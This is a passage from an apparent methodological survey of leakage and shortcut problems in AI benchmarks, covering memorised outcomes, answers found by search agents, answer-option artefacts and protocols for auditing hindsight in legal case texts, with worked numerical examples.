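Researchers' preferences were also noisy. Before the discussions, their choices matched those of other researchers 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Misreading a proposal explained 17 percent of the disagreements, and different expectations about how an experiment would turn out explained 23 percent. The team kept only pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, and the team estimated that other researchers would agree with the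 labels 77 percent of the time. Because these pairs were clear-cut cases, this figure overstates how often experts agree about proposals in general.

The 77 percent can also be used to estimate how many labels are wrong. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and two researchers independently find it with the same probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

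This equals 0.77 when a is about 0.87, which would make roughly one label in eight wrong. If researchers share a mistaken belief about what makes a good project, more labels could be wrong without lowering agreement.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time at maximum effort and 48 percent at low effort. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, and the pairs overlap because some proposals appear in as many as ten of them. No other model did clearly better than chance.

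Part of the problem was that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but only on 18 pairs. Another possible reason is that Opus 4.6 had filtered out the proposals it rated weak before any researcher saw them. A model that makes similar judgments would have little basis for telling good from bad among the rest, and might do better on an unfiltered set.

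A reader of the forum post announcing *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for five questions with three proposals each, or about six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion. A hiring committee or funder would usually spend longer on a decision that commits someone to months of work.

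### Answer options in biology tests

The writer of a multiple-choice test knows which option is correct, and the options can reveal it. Developers use such tests to judge whether a model has dangerous biological knowledge. One of the most common is the biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which has four options per question.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42 percent of these questions, compared with the 25 percent expected if length were unrelated to correctness. Options such as "All of the above" are also correct most of the time. The researchers tested a small model, gemma-2b-it, on all 24 orderings of the options, and it answered 172 questions correctly in every ordering. When they removed the question text and left only the options, it still answered 39 of those 172 correctly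 in every ordering.

A year later, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models the answer options without the questions. All three picked the correct option for 405 of the 1,273 items, or 31.8 percent. If the models had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. The paper set these 405 items aside and kept the other 868 as a more robust version of the test.

An item is not always faulty when a model can answer it without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of an item with four options: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it could work out that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer it properly. *BenchMarker* therefore also has models guess the missing question, and flags an item only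 if they find the answer from the options but guess the wrong question. Some of the 405 WMDP items might pass this stricter check, so the robust version may leave out some questions that do measure knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtering a model's training data had kept dangerous knowledge out, so low scores were the desired result. Items that a model can solve from the answer options alone keep its score up however well the filter works, which can make a successful filter look like a failure. In tests of predicting court decisions, a shortcut like this can make a model look skilled.

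Later test designers changed the format. LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of questions about practical biology research, lets a model decline to answer, which makes guessing easier to detect. The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test requires the test taker to mark every correct statement in a list. With five statements, a random guesser has a 1 in 32 chance of getting the whole list right, compared with 1 in 4 on a four-option multiple-choice question. The wording of a statement can still suggest whether it is true, so this format also needs a run in which the model sees the statements without the question.

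## Outcomes the model has memorised or can look up

The document in which the European Court of Human Rights questioned Hungary about its prisons in 2014 cannot contain the ruling, because the judges had not made one yet. A language model trained in 2026 may still have memorised the ruling, because its training data could include the judgment or an article about it. A model with a search engine could also find either one during the test.

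*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, distinguishes leakage through the input from parametric leakage, where the model's weights contain the information. Cleaning a dataset does not remove parametric leakage. Public judgments, published case reports and papers are the most exposed to it. Hospital records are usually private, which is one advantage of the Boston emergency study over benchmarks built from journal cases.

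### Recall and knowledge of later events

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a model's forecast for a case before the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The model was supposed to use only what people knew by a set date. It gave a probability of 0.00, which was exactly right, but the facts it cited came from two weeks after that date. A second program rejected those facts and had the model replace them. The new forecast, which used sources from 2015 to 2017, was 0.15.

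Legal prediction leaked less on average than the study's other tasks, because models mostly cited precedents and procedural history that were years old. But checking the cited facts can miss memorisation, since a model that has memorised a ruling can still support it with old precedents. Even the 0.15 may partly reflect memorisation.

A model can also benefit from later knowledge without having read about the case. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Llama 2 70B excerpts from 1,000 company earnings calls held between September and November 2019 and asked it to predict each firm's risks for 2020. The model mentioned COVID-19, a name that did not exist when the calls took place, in 12.2 percent of its answers. When the prompt told it to consider only information up to the call, it still did so in 6.8 percent.

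They define lookahead bias by splitting an outcome into the part that someone could have predicted at the time and a remainder, ε, that nobody could have. A model has lookahead bias if its predictions are correlated with the remainder:

Cov(prediction, ε) ≠ 0

Very close elections are a good test for memorised outcomes because their results are almost entirely unpredictable beforehand. Given the candidates' biographies, the model picked the winner in 70 to 80 percent of US House races with margins of 0.5 to 2 percent. Court rulings are a less clean test because nobody knows how predictable each one was. Later information can still leak into these forecasts, though. A model forecasting the outcome of a claim that a worker filed in 2018 may have access to a higher court's 2019 decision changing the relevant rule, which the worker's lawyer could not have known about.

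Even a faint memory can raise a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, explain why using the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better. If memory pulls an honest forecast a fraction w of the way towards the truth, the error falls by:

honest error × w(2 − w)

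Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would have given 40 percent to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. A partial memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent, lowers the score to 0.09. That reduction is three quarters of what perfect recall would achieve. Memory helps most when the model would otherwise have thought the outcome unlikely. If the model would have forecast 15 percent in the appeal case without remembering the ruling, recalling it improved the Brier score by only 0.0225.

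Zhang and Stadie tested the effect of leaked outcomes by training two copies of a Qwen model on text that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. A single document about a question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the other's, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest.

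### Hiding which case it is

Researchers often change the names in a case so that a model cannot recognise it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports such a check on CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test in which a model reads a passage from a US court opinion and picks the holding of the case that the passage cites. A version of GPT-6 scored 73.8 percent on the original passages, 73.3 percent with fictitious names and 72.3 percent with the citation removed. It scored 41.7 percent when given only the citation, where guessing would score 20 percent.

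The model had memorised many of the cases, but their names made little difference when it had the passage. The paper concludes that the answers do not depend on recognising the case. That may be too strong, because a model might recognise a case from the passage itself. When Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from 100 earnings-call excerpts, GPT-4 still identified the company in 70 percent of them, and in 61 percent when they also removed its products. The facts of a lawsuit contain plenty of similar detail. Removing more of it would make recognition harder but also remove information that a forecaster could legitimately use.

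Kitson and Constantinou had Claude rename the variables in 26 published causal networks. They later asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate each network from 0 to 10 on how easily someone could identify it, and separately on how much the variable names and descriptions suggested about causes. Renaming sometimes made a network harder to identify but gave more hints about causes. With only the variable names shown, the recognition score for a network about shipping risk fell from 6 to 2, but its hint score rose from 4 to 7. The ratings are one model's opinion and look noisy, since the recognition score for a network about barley rose from 4 to 8 after the renaming.

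Some famous networks remained easy to identify. Claude recognised one about patient monitoring partly because it had 37 variables, including groups related to ventilation and heart rate.

Neither rating was associated with how much accuracy improved when the researchers combined the language models' answers with statistical methods. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because they measured the improvement over whichever of the two was more accurate alone, and combining could not improve on a model that had memorised a network perfectly.

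Kitson and Constantinou also published the language models' own scores, which allow a more direct check. The average F1 was 0.56 on the 13 networks that Claude rated most recognisable under their new names and 0.58 on the other 13. Recognition therefore gave no visible advantage, but the more recognisable networks were also larger (33 variables on average, compared with 24), which could have hidden a modest advantage.

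### Answers found during the test

A model with a search engine can look up answers it has not memorised. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. For about 3 percent of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15 percent, so the effect on the whole test was at most about half a point. However, the agents could still find copies on other sites.

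Medical exam questions are more widely copied. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks and used a language model to flag pages that contained the answer. The first column of figures below comes from their counts.

| Benchmark | Questions with answer found | Score without search | Score with search |
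|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE, medical subset | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Finding a page with the answer clearly helped the agent. On MedQA, its tentative answer was right 8 percent of the time just before it found such a page and 90 percent of the time one step later, though the researchers counted a missing answer as wrong.

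Yet the flagged pages explain only a small part of what search added. On MedXpertQA, they account for at most 0.9 of the 12 points added. On MedMCQA, the agent was right on 95 percent of the questions whose answers it found and 85 percent of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, finding answers added about 2.4 points to the total score, while search as a whole added 15. The remaining gain could come from legitimate research or from leaks that the detector missed. In a check on Medbullets, the detector caught 83 percent of the pages that people had marked as revealing the answer.

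Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4 percent, based on the HLE subset. This seems too high, since the agent found the answer to only 3 of the 149 questions (2 percent). The 4 percent figure matches the difference between the full score and the score on questions for which the search returned no benchmark-related site, and those questions may have been harder.

Frequent exposure to answers doesn't necessarily raise the score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99 percent with search and 97 percent without. The score without search may still include memorised answers, since MedQA has been public since 2021. Restricting an agent to trusted sources may prevent leakage on some benchmarks but not others. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated sources such as the medical database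 PubMed, found no MedQA answers, but its leakage rate was 78 percent on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

Researchers also use date filters to try to limit a search to pages from before the outcome. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these filters on about 390 forecasting questions, collecting roughly 100 pages for each. For 41 percent of the questions, Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55 percent. One of these pages was a missile database that first appeared in 2017 and that its owners kept updating through 2023. Another was a 2016 article with a list of related stories that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.

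A document can also reveal the answer by not mentioning an event. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter let through a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and included no war.

El Lahib and colleagues then tested the model gpt-oss-120b on 93 questions from 2025, giving it different sets of pages. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that revealed or strongly suggested the answer. The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary test, because the researchers chose questions for which they had found a page with the answer, and in the leaking condition the model saw about five leaking pages without the 70 or so clean ones.

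Even with perfect date filtering, a search engine's ranking can reflect later events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about US politics, although the date gained that association only in 2021. A legal search engine might similarly favour precedents that became important because of the ruling the model is supposed to forecast. A frozen copy of the web excludes later pages, but the ranking method would also have to be old, or too simple to be influenced by later events.

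### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

A model cannot have memorised the outcome of a case decided after its training cutoff. Researchers therefore often compare a model's scores on cases from before and after the cutoff, and treat lower scores on the later cases as a sign of memorisation. Ovcharov made this comparison for European court decisions and found no sign that models were more accurate on decisions they could have seen. However, only two of the models had published cutoffs early enough for every 2025 decision to be new to them.

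Stated cutoffs are also unreliable. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o, which had an official cutoff of October 2023, that its cutoff was November 2023. It then correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month, though it may have guessed from earlier reports. The release date is a safer limit on what a model could know, as long as nobody updates the model or its instructions afterwards.

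Comparing a model's scores on cases from before and after its training cutoff can mislead even when the cutoff is exact, because the cases may become harder or easier over time. In the Strasbourg study, the simple word-counting model did much worse on the facts in 2020 judgments than on those in 2019 judgments, though it could not have memorised either year's test cases. A researcher who saw the same drop in a language model with a cutoff at the end of 2019 could easily have attributed it to memorisation.

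The model's legitimate knowledge also goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on earlier questions than on later ones, by up to 0.061 on a Brier scale. The usual check would have treated this difference as evidence of leakage in all four models, even though leakage was impossible.

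The comparison can also miss leakage. If the newer cases are easier, a model that has memorised the older ones may score equally well on both. Zhang and Stadie prove that no one can determine the amount of leakage from scores alone, however many questions a test has. If a model's average Brier error before the cutoff is 0.15, its error without leakage could have been anything from 0.15 to 1.

One remedy is to compare the model with a control model that has not seen any of the outcomes:

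leakage = (model's score before − after) − (control's score before − after)

If the model falls from 80 to 70 percent and the control from 74 to 69 percent on the same cases, the estimated leakage is 5 points. This estimate is valid only if both models' performance would have changed by the same amount without leakage. A control that is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge leads to an overestimate of leakage.

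The other remedy is to look for a sudden jump in performance at the model's training cutoff, on the assumption that performance without leakage changes gradually. Zhang and Stadie found jumps of about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each at its own cutoff, on a coding benchmark with known contamination. On forecasting questions, four newer models showed no significant jump when compared with controls from other developers. But GPT-5.5 showed a significant jump of 0.078 when compared with archived live forecasts by older models from the same family.

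The tests that found no effect could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. Since planting 64 documents per question produced an effect of only 0.063, a lot of memorisation could have gone undetected. A single court may not decide enough cases near a model's cutoff for a test to detect smaller effects.

Using only recent cases can also make the answers easier to guess. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Any answer known by 2025 had to be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and 10 percent in another, had a similar flaw. Recent lawsuits that already have a result ended quickly, so they probably include more early withdrawals and fewer long discrimination trials than older ones. That would change the test's difficulty at the same point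 where researchers are looking for memorisation.

### Models trained only on earlier text

Sarkar and Vafa recommend models whose training text ends before the period under study. *NoLBERT* (2025) presents a model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a family of models with a different cutoff for each year. Such models cannot recall later events, as long as nobody used later knowledge to choose their training text. For example, a collection of news about only the companies that still exist would make small firms of the past look healthier than they were.

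These models are far smaller than frontier models, so they can show how well a date-limited model forecasts a case but not how much of a frontier model's score comes from memory. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests the suspect model itself by checking whether its forecasts are more accurate for prompts that were probably in its training data. But higher accuracy on those prompts may also reflect legitimate knowledge of their subjects, since text that appears often in training may concern subjects the model knows well. Zhang and Stadie add that methods for detecting whether a particular text was in a large training set do little better than chance.

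*Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of how models read central-bank statements, uses a simpler probe. It gives the model only a date and asks about an outcome reported only in later text. For a court, the equivalent would be to give the model a case's name and ask who won. A model that has never seen the outcome does not guess at random, and in Strasbourg always answering "violation" can beat a coin toss, so chance is the wrong baseline. The name of a Strasbourg case also includes the state that the applicant is suing, so a fair baseline would be a predictor given only the state.

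## Which protocols detect outcome leakage and what each one misses

A model that cannot name the winner from a case's name alone has probably not memorised the verdict, but it may still infer the verdict from the statement of facts. Researchers can use six protocols to check the text for such leaks, and a hypothetical benchmark can show how the protocols work together.

The benchmark contains 400 disputes over tenancy deposits. Tenants won half of them, so guessing scores 50 percent. A model sees the type of dispute, the sum at stake and a statement of facts, and predicts who won. A language model gets 312 right, or 78 percent. All the decisions were made after the model's release, so it cannot have memorised them. For tests that require training, the auditors train a small text classifier on 4,000 earlier disputes.

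### Dating every field

The protocol that takes the least work is an availability audit, which uses no model. For each input field, the auditor records who wrote it, when, and whether the writer knew the result. The auditor then compares the date with the day someone would need the forecast. Here that is day 45, when both sides have filed their evidence. The adjudicator decides on day 60.

| Field | Author | Written | Author knew the result |
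|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dispute | Tenant | Day 0 | No |
| Sum at stake | Clerk, copying from the decision | Day 62 | Yes |
| Statement of facts | Adjudicator | Day 60 | Yes |

The sum is easy to replace because the tenant also gave one on the application form. The statement of facts, which makes up most of the input, is harder to replace.

Princeton University offers a template for such audits, called a model info sheet. Researchers who claim to predict future outcomes must use it to explain why all their test data come from later than their training data. But outcomes can leak even when the dates are in order. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that a company released in hospitals across the United States. One of its inputs was whether the patient had been prescribed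 antibiotics. Doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect sepsis, so the prescription can predate the recorded diagnosis and still reflect the doctor's conclusion.

A field that fails the audit could leak the outcome, but the audit cannot show whether that field raised any score. The audit also misses later edits to a field that carries an early date. It misses the selection of cases too, because no field records, for example, that the benchmark includes only disputes that ended in a written decision.

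### Partial-input baselines

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the partial-input protocol in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The auditor picks a part of the input that should not be enough to answer, cuts every training and test case down to that part, trains a new model from scratch, and tests it. A score well above guessing means that the dataset is partly solvable in a way its designers did not intend.

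The classifier in the invented audit scores 66 percent when given only the type of dispute and the sum copied from the decision. It scores 58 percent when the auditors take the sum from the application form instead. Using the sum from the decision therefore added 8 points, perhaps because adjudicators correct it as they decide. The other 8 points above guessing may be legitimate, since tenants may win disputes about cleaning more often than disputes about rent.

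Many benchmarks come without training data, so Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, suggest training a model on four fifths of the test set and scoring it on the rest, rotating until every question has been scored. They applied this to questions about images and videos, without showing them to the model. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, a small language model scored 24.7 before this training and 42.7 after. One pattern it could learn was that the answer to more than half of the counting questions was "2".

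Training barely helped on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3 percent of the multiple-choice questions without the image, mostly from prior knowledge. An auditor should therefore run both a trained and an untrained model. Related cases, such as several disputes with one landlord, should stay in the same fifth of the data, because otherwise the model may use the landlord's identity to predict the outcome.

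A high partial-input score does not prove that a model given the full input uses the same cue. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports that models trained on full inputs mostly succeeded on edited examples that partial-input models were bound to get wrong. In *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026), a classifier could detect a statistical signal in synthetic training data, but models did not measurably rely on it. Auditors can test for reliance on a cue by changing it and checking whether the score changes. When the auditors correct the sum in the invented benchmark, the language model still scores 78 percent, so it gained nothing from the leak in that field.

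A low score from a partial-input baseline is weak evidence that there is no leak, because a leak may be visible only when two parts of the input are combined. Feng and colleagues showed this on a task that asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They hid the answer in two code words, one in each sentence. Neither word gave the answer alone, so every partial-input baseline failed, while a model that saw both sentences could score 100 percent. In the original data, a model given only the second sentence scored 70.1 percent. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6 percent, although that noun looks useless to a human reader.

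Deposit disputes could leak the outcome in a similar way. Suppose a tenant claims £900 and the statement of facts describes deductions that leave £640. Together the two figures suggest a partial win, though neither reveals much alone. A baseline that leaves out the statement of facts cannot detect hindsight in it.

### Expert marks and the leakage gap

People who know how a tribunal writes can look for leaks directly. At least two of them read each input without the decision and mark whether it reveals the result, where it does so, and whether it states the result or only implies it. The auditor then compares the model's scores on marked and clean cases:

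leakage gap = accuracy on marked cases − accuracy on clean cases

In the invented audit, the readers mark 100 of the 400 disputes. The language model gets 90 of those right (90 percent) and 222 of the other 300 (74 percent), a gap of 16 points with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 24. If the marked disputes would otherwise have been as easy as the unmarked ones, the leaks raised the overall score by only 4 points, from 74 percent to 78.

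That assumption may be wrong, because a judge may write more bluntly about hopeless claims, which are easy to predict anyway. The clean cases also contain whatever the readers overlooked. With two readers, the auditor can estimate how much that is by a method that ecologists use to count animals, called capture-recapture. If one reader marks a cases, the other marks b, and they have m in common, the estimated total is:

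total ≈ a × b / m

Suppose one reader marked 80 disputes and the other marked 70, with 50 in common. Together they found 100, and the estimated total is 112, so they missed about 12. The formula assumes that each reader finds leaks independently and that all leaks are equally noticeable. In practice both readers will miss the subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher than 112.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a related method in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a study of why people prefer some texts to others. They had programs propose explanations in rounds, and used the share of new ones in the last round to estimate the value of those still undiscovered. An auditor could do the same by having a language model list leaking phrases. If a fifth of the phrases in the last round are new, the list is far from complete. But the method can only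 estimate what more searching of the same sort would find, so a search limited to phrases gives no estimate of the effect of leaving facts out.

### Deleting suspect words

The auditor can also remove the phrases that give away the result. Removing them only from the test cases shows how much an already trained model relies on them. Retraining with them removed from the training cases as well shows how well a model can do without them.

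In the hypothetical audit, the classifier scores 74 percent on the original text, 70 percent when the phrases are removed from the test cases, and 73 percent after retraining without them. The language model was not trained on these disputes, so only the test-time removal applies to it, and its score falls from 78 to 77 percent.

A drop may only reflect damaged text, so the auditor should also delete the same number of random words. Brown and colleagues used a similar control when they removed whole questions from VSI-Bench. On the full benchmark, one model scored 12.4 points higher with the video than without it. That gap grew to 16.7 points when they removed the 54 percent of questions that were easiest to guess from answer patterns, but stayed at 12.4 on average when they removed the same number at random.

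If the auditor deletes a three-word phrase only from a classifier's vocabulary, overlapping phrases still contain most of its words. Without "claimant failed to", the classifier may still use "the claimant failed" and "failed to prove". Removing the words from the text itself avoids this.

The result also depends on the list of phrases. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, the employment tribunal study, a language model chose the phrases, and a law professor and a doctoral candidate each checked a sample of 30. The two agreed on whether a phrase was a leak in 73 percent of cases. The language model agreed with the candidate on 67 percent and with the professor on 53 percent, while a coin toss would agree on about half. Watson and colleagues argue that their experiments needed a list rich in leaks, not a perfect one. That is reasonable for showing that leaks can produce a high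 score, but an imperfect list can't show that the remaining text is free of leaks.

### Two readings of what survives deletion

Deletion gave similar results in the tribunal study and in HINDAUDIT, the audit of hospital benchmarks, but the researchers interpreted them in opposite ways. In the tribunal study, Watson and colleagues found that their model kept most of its score, and concluded that it was using genuine legal signals. In HINDAUDIT, Zhu and colleagues found that retrospective case text kept its advantage over triage records, and concluded that filtering out diagnosis names leaves most of the extra information in place. They treat that advantage as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight.

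Deletion cannot decide between these readings, because the remaining score has two possible sources:

score after deletion = guessing + legitimate information + leakage that the list missed

In the invented audit, the language model scores 77 percent after deletion, 27 points above guessing. The deletion test cannot show how many of those points come from facts that both parties knew before the decision and how many come from the adjudicator's choice of what to mention. The split could be 27 and 0, or 10 and 17, and the score would still be 77 percent. Deleting a longer list of words does not solve this. Zhu and colleagues deleted diagnosis terms together with words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay and medical history. A word-based classifier still picked the right diagnosis for 49.9 percent of the summaries, compared with 49.1 percent before the deletion and 35.8 percent from the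 patient's main complaint alone.

These studies lack a text of the same cases that contains everything people could legitimately have known and no hindsight. If a model does as well on that text as on the cleaned judgment, Watson and colleagues' reading is right for that benchmark. If it does worse, some of the score that survives cleaning is leakage. The tribunal study had no earlier text. Zhu and colleagues had triage records, so their reading is better supported, but those records are too sparse to settle the question.

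### Two mistakes in masking and scoring

One of two problems Zhu and colleagues ran into during their own audit came from replacing each diagnosis term with a placeholder instead of deleting it. The word-based classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1 to 52.5 percent, even though the most revealing words were gone, probably because the placeholders showed how often and where the doctor had named the diagnosis, which differs between diseases. With deletion, its accuracy was 49.5 percent. Choosing placeholders or deletion made little difference to the language models they checked.

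A court benchmark could have the same problem. If the auditor replaces "struck out" with a blank marker, and the phrase occurs only in failed claims, the marker reveals that the claim failed. Deleting the phrase is safer, though a broken sentence can still show that something was removed.

The second problem was comparing raw probabilities from two different classifiers, one that used the patient's main complaint and one that used the summary. Zhu and colleagues had decided in advance to compare the average probability that each classifier assigned to the correct diagnosis. These averages differed by only 0.002, although the summary classifier was right 13.4 percentage points more often.

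An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Classifier A is right half the time. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30 when it is right and 0.10 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.20. Classifier B is right only 30 percent of the time, but it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50 when it is right and 0.07 when it is wrong, so its average is also about 0.20.

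Comparing accuracy avoids the problem, as does using a score that penalises both underconfidence and overconfidence, such as the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Another solution is to rescale each classifier's probabilities on separate data until they match how often it is right. When Zhu and colleagues did this, the difference rose from 0.002 to 0.131. They still reported the planned test as failed because they had set the rule beforehand.

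### Comparing two texts of the same cases

A paired-text comparison like the one for Strasbourg needs texts that predate the decision, so the deposit auditors obtain the complete files for 200 of their disputes. They also ask housing lawyers who do not know the outcomes to write a statement of facts from each file in the adjudicator's usual format. The language model then reads each version separately.

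| Text | Right, of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator's statement of facts | 156 | 78% |
| The same, with suspect phrases deleted | 154 | 77% |
| Lawyers' summary of the full file | 140 | 70% |
| Tenant's application form only | 128 | 64% |

The adjudicator's text gives the model a 14-point advantage over the application form. That is an upper bound on leakage, since the form lacks the landlord's side. To find the margin of error, the auditor counts the disputes in which the two texts led to different results. The model was right only with the adjudicator's text in 46 disputes (call this b) and right only with the form in 18 (c). With n disputes in total:

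difference = (b − c) / n = 28 / 200 = 14 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(64 − 3.92) / 200 = 3.9 points

The 95 percent confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 6.4 to 21.6 points. Allowing for sampling error, leakage could account for up to about 22 points. Treating the two scores as coming from different disputes would have given a wider margin, 8.8 points instead of 7.6. Zhu and colleagues computed their intervals by repeatedly redrawing patients at random from their sample, which also works for more complicated scores. If one judgment covers several claims, the auditor should redraw whole judgments.

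The lawyers' summaries give a more direct estimate. The model scores 8 points lower on them than on the adjudicator's text, with an interval of about 1 to 15 points. It got 34 disputes right only with the adjudicator's version and 18 right only with the lawyers'. After deletion, the model still scored 27 points above guessing. It scores 20 points above guessing on the lawyers' summaries, so those 20 are legitimate, and the other 7 are probably leakage that the list missed. Each of the two readings would then be correct for part of the score. But 7 points is about as large as the margin of error, and halving that margin would take about 800 disputes.

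A paired comparison can also mislead. The lawyers may write less clearly than the adjudicator, which would make leakage look larger than it is. A model that has memorised the verdicts would do well on every version, which would shrink the gap. Complete files may survive only for unusual disputes. If the benchmark's designers kept only disputes that ended in a decision, the comparison can't detect the effect of that selection, because both texts share it.

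### Forecasts registered before the outcome

The sixth protocol uses cases that are still open. The auditor fixes the model, the prompt, the list of cases and the scoring rule, deposits dated forecasts where nobody can change them, and waits for the decisions. The forecasts must come before the decision itself, not just before its publication, because a document written between the two may reflect the result.

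The deposit auditors register forecasts for 150 pending disputes, using lawyers' summaries of the files. Six months later, adjudicators have decided 120 of them and the parties have settled the other 30. The model is right in 78 of the 120 decided disputes, or 65 percent, with a confidence interval of roughly 56 to 74 percent. The interval includes the 70 percent it scored on earlier summaries but not the benchmark's 78 percent. Tenants won 66 of the 120, so always answering "tenant" would have scored 55 percent. The model's accuracy is only just distinguishable from that.

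The score on the full list also depends on the 30 settlements. It would be 52 percent if the model had been wrong about all of them and 72 percent if it had been right about all of them. Dropping the settlements without saying so would bring back the selection that registration was supposed to prevent.

An outcome that does not exist yet cannot leak through memory or hindsight, so a good score on undecided disputes is the best available evidence of forecasting ability, though not of legal reasoning. A lower score than on the benchmark does not prove leakage, since the new disputes may be harder. Developers may also have replaced the model by the time enough disputes are decided.

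### Planting leaks to test the detector

None of these protocols has a known error rate, so an auditor who finds no leaks can't tell whether the benchmark is clean or the detector is poor. To distinguish the two, the auditor could plant leaks in clean text and count how many the detector finds.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a way to test methods that highlight the words behind a model's answer. The researcher invents tokens absent from the data, inserts them into some examples, and sets the labels of those examples to match. If the rule involves two tokens, the researcher also adds single tokens to ordinary examples, so that the presence of one doesn't by itself predict the label. Made-up tokens are far easier to detect than a judge's choice of facts, so a detector that finds the tokens may still miss leakage from that choice.

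In November, Liu and Yang ran a larger test with planted flaws, reported in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026). They trained eight models on data from a stroke trial, made 24 copies with one flaw each, and mixed them with the originals. A flaw might be a reversed risk factor or a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and could only query its predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. All three misses were on the same model, whose reversed risk factor had the smallest effect of any they planted.

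It also raised many false or trivial alarms. A program could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60 percent of these failed the check. Most of the failures were real but small irregularities, while 15 percent of the 1,089 were not found in the model at all. It also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of unflawed models, which are needed because an auditor that flags everything would otherwise look perfect.

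The 96 percent detection rate is weak evidence that the audit can find outcome leakage. Liu and Yang planted flaws in prediction models, not in case texts, and the prompt named the three types of problem to look for. A script written for those three types found all 24 flaws. Their design would still transfer well to a test of leakage detection. They hid the answer key, fixed the scoring rules before the first audit, included clean controls and had a program check each report.

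To adapt this method to leaks, an auditor could take the lawyers' summaries, add a sentence stating the verdict to 20 of them, have other lawyers who know the result rewrite another 20, and leave the remaining 160 unchanged. Suppose the expert readers flag 19 of the 20 stated verdicts, 5 of the 20 rewritten summaries and 16 of the 160 clean ones. They catch 95 percent of the stated verdicts but only 25 percent of the rewritten summaries, which is not far above their false alarm rate of 10 percent. Their judgment that a text is clean would then be almost no evidence that the choice of facts was free of hindsight.

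In a stronger experiment, researchers would tell some writers that the tenant won and others that the landlord won, regardless of who actually won, and have both groups summarise the same file. If the language model predicts a tenant win more often from the first group's summaries, only the writers' belief about the result can explain it. This would measure the effect of hindsight on case texts without relying on anyone to recognise it.

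### Statistical models of construct validity

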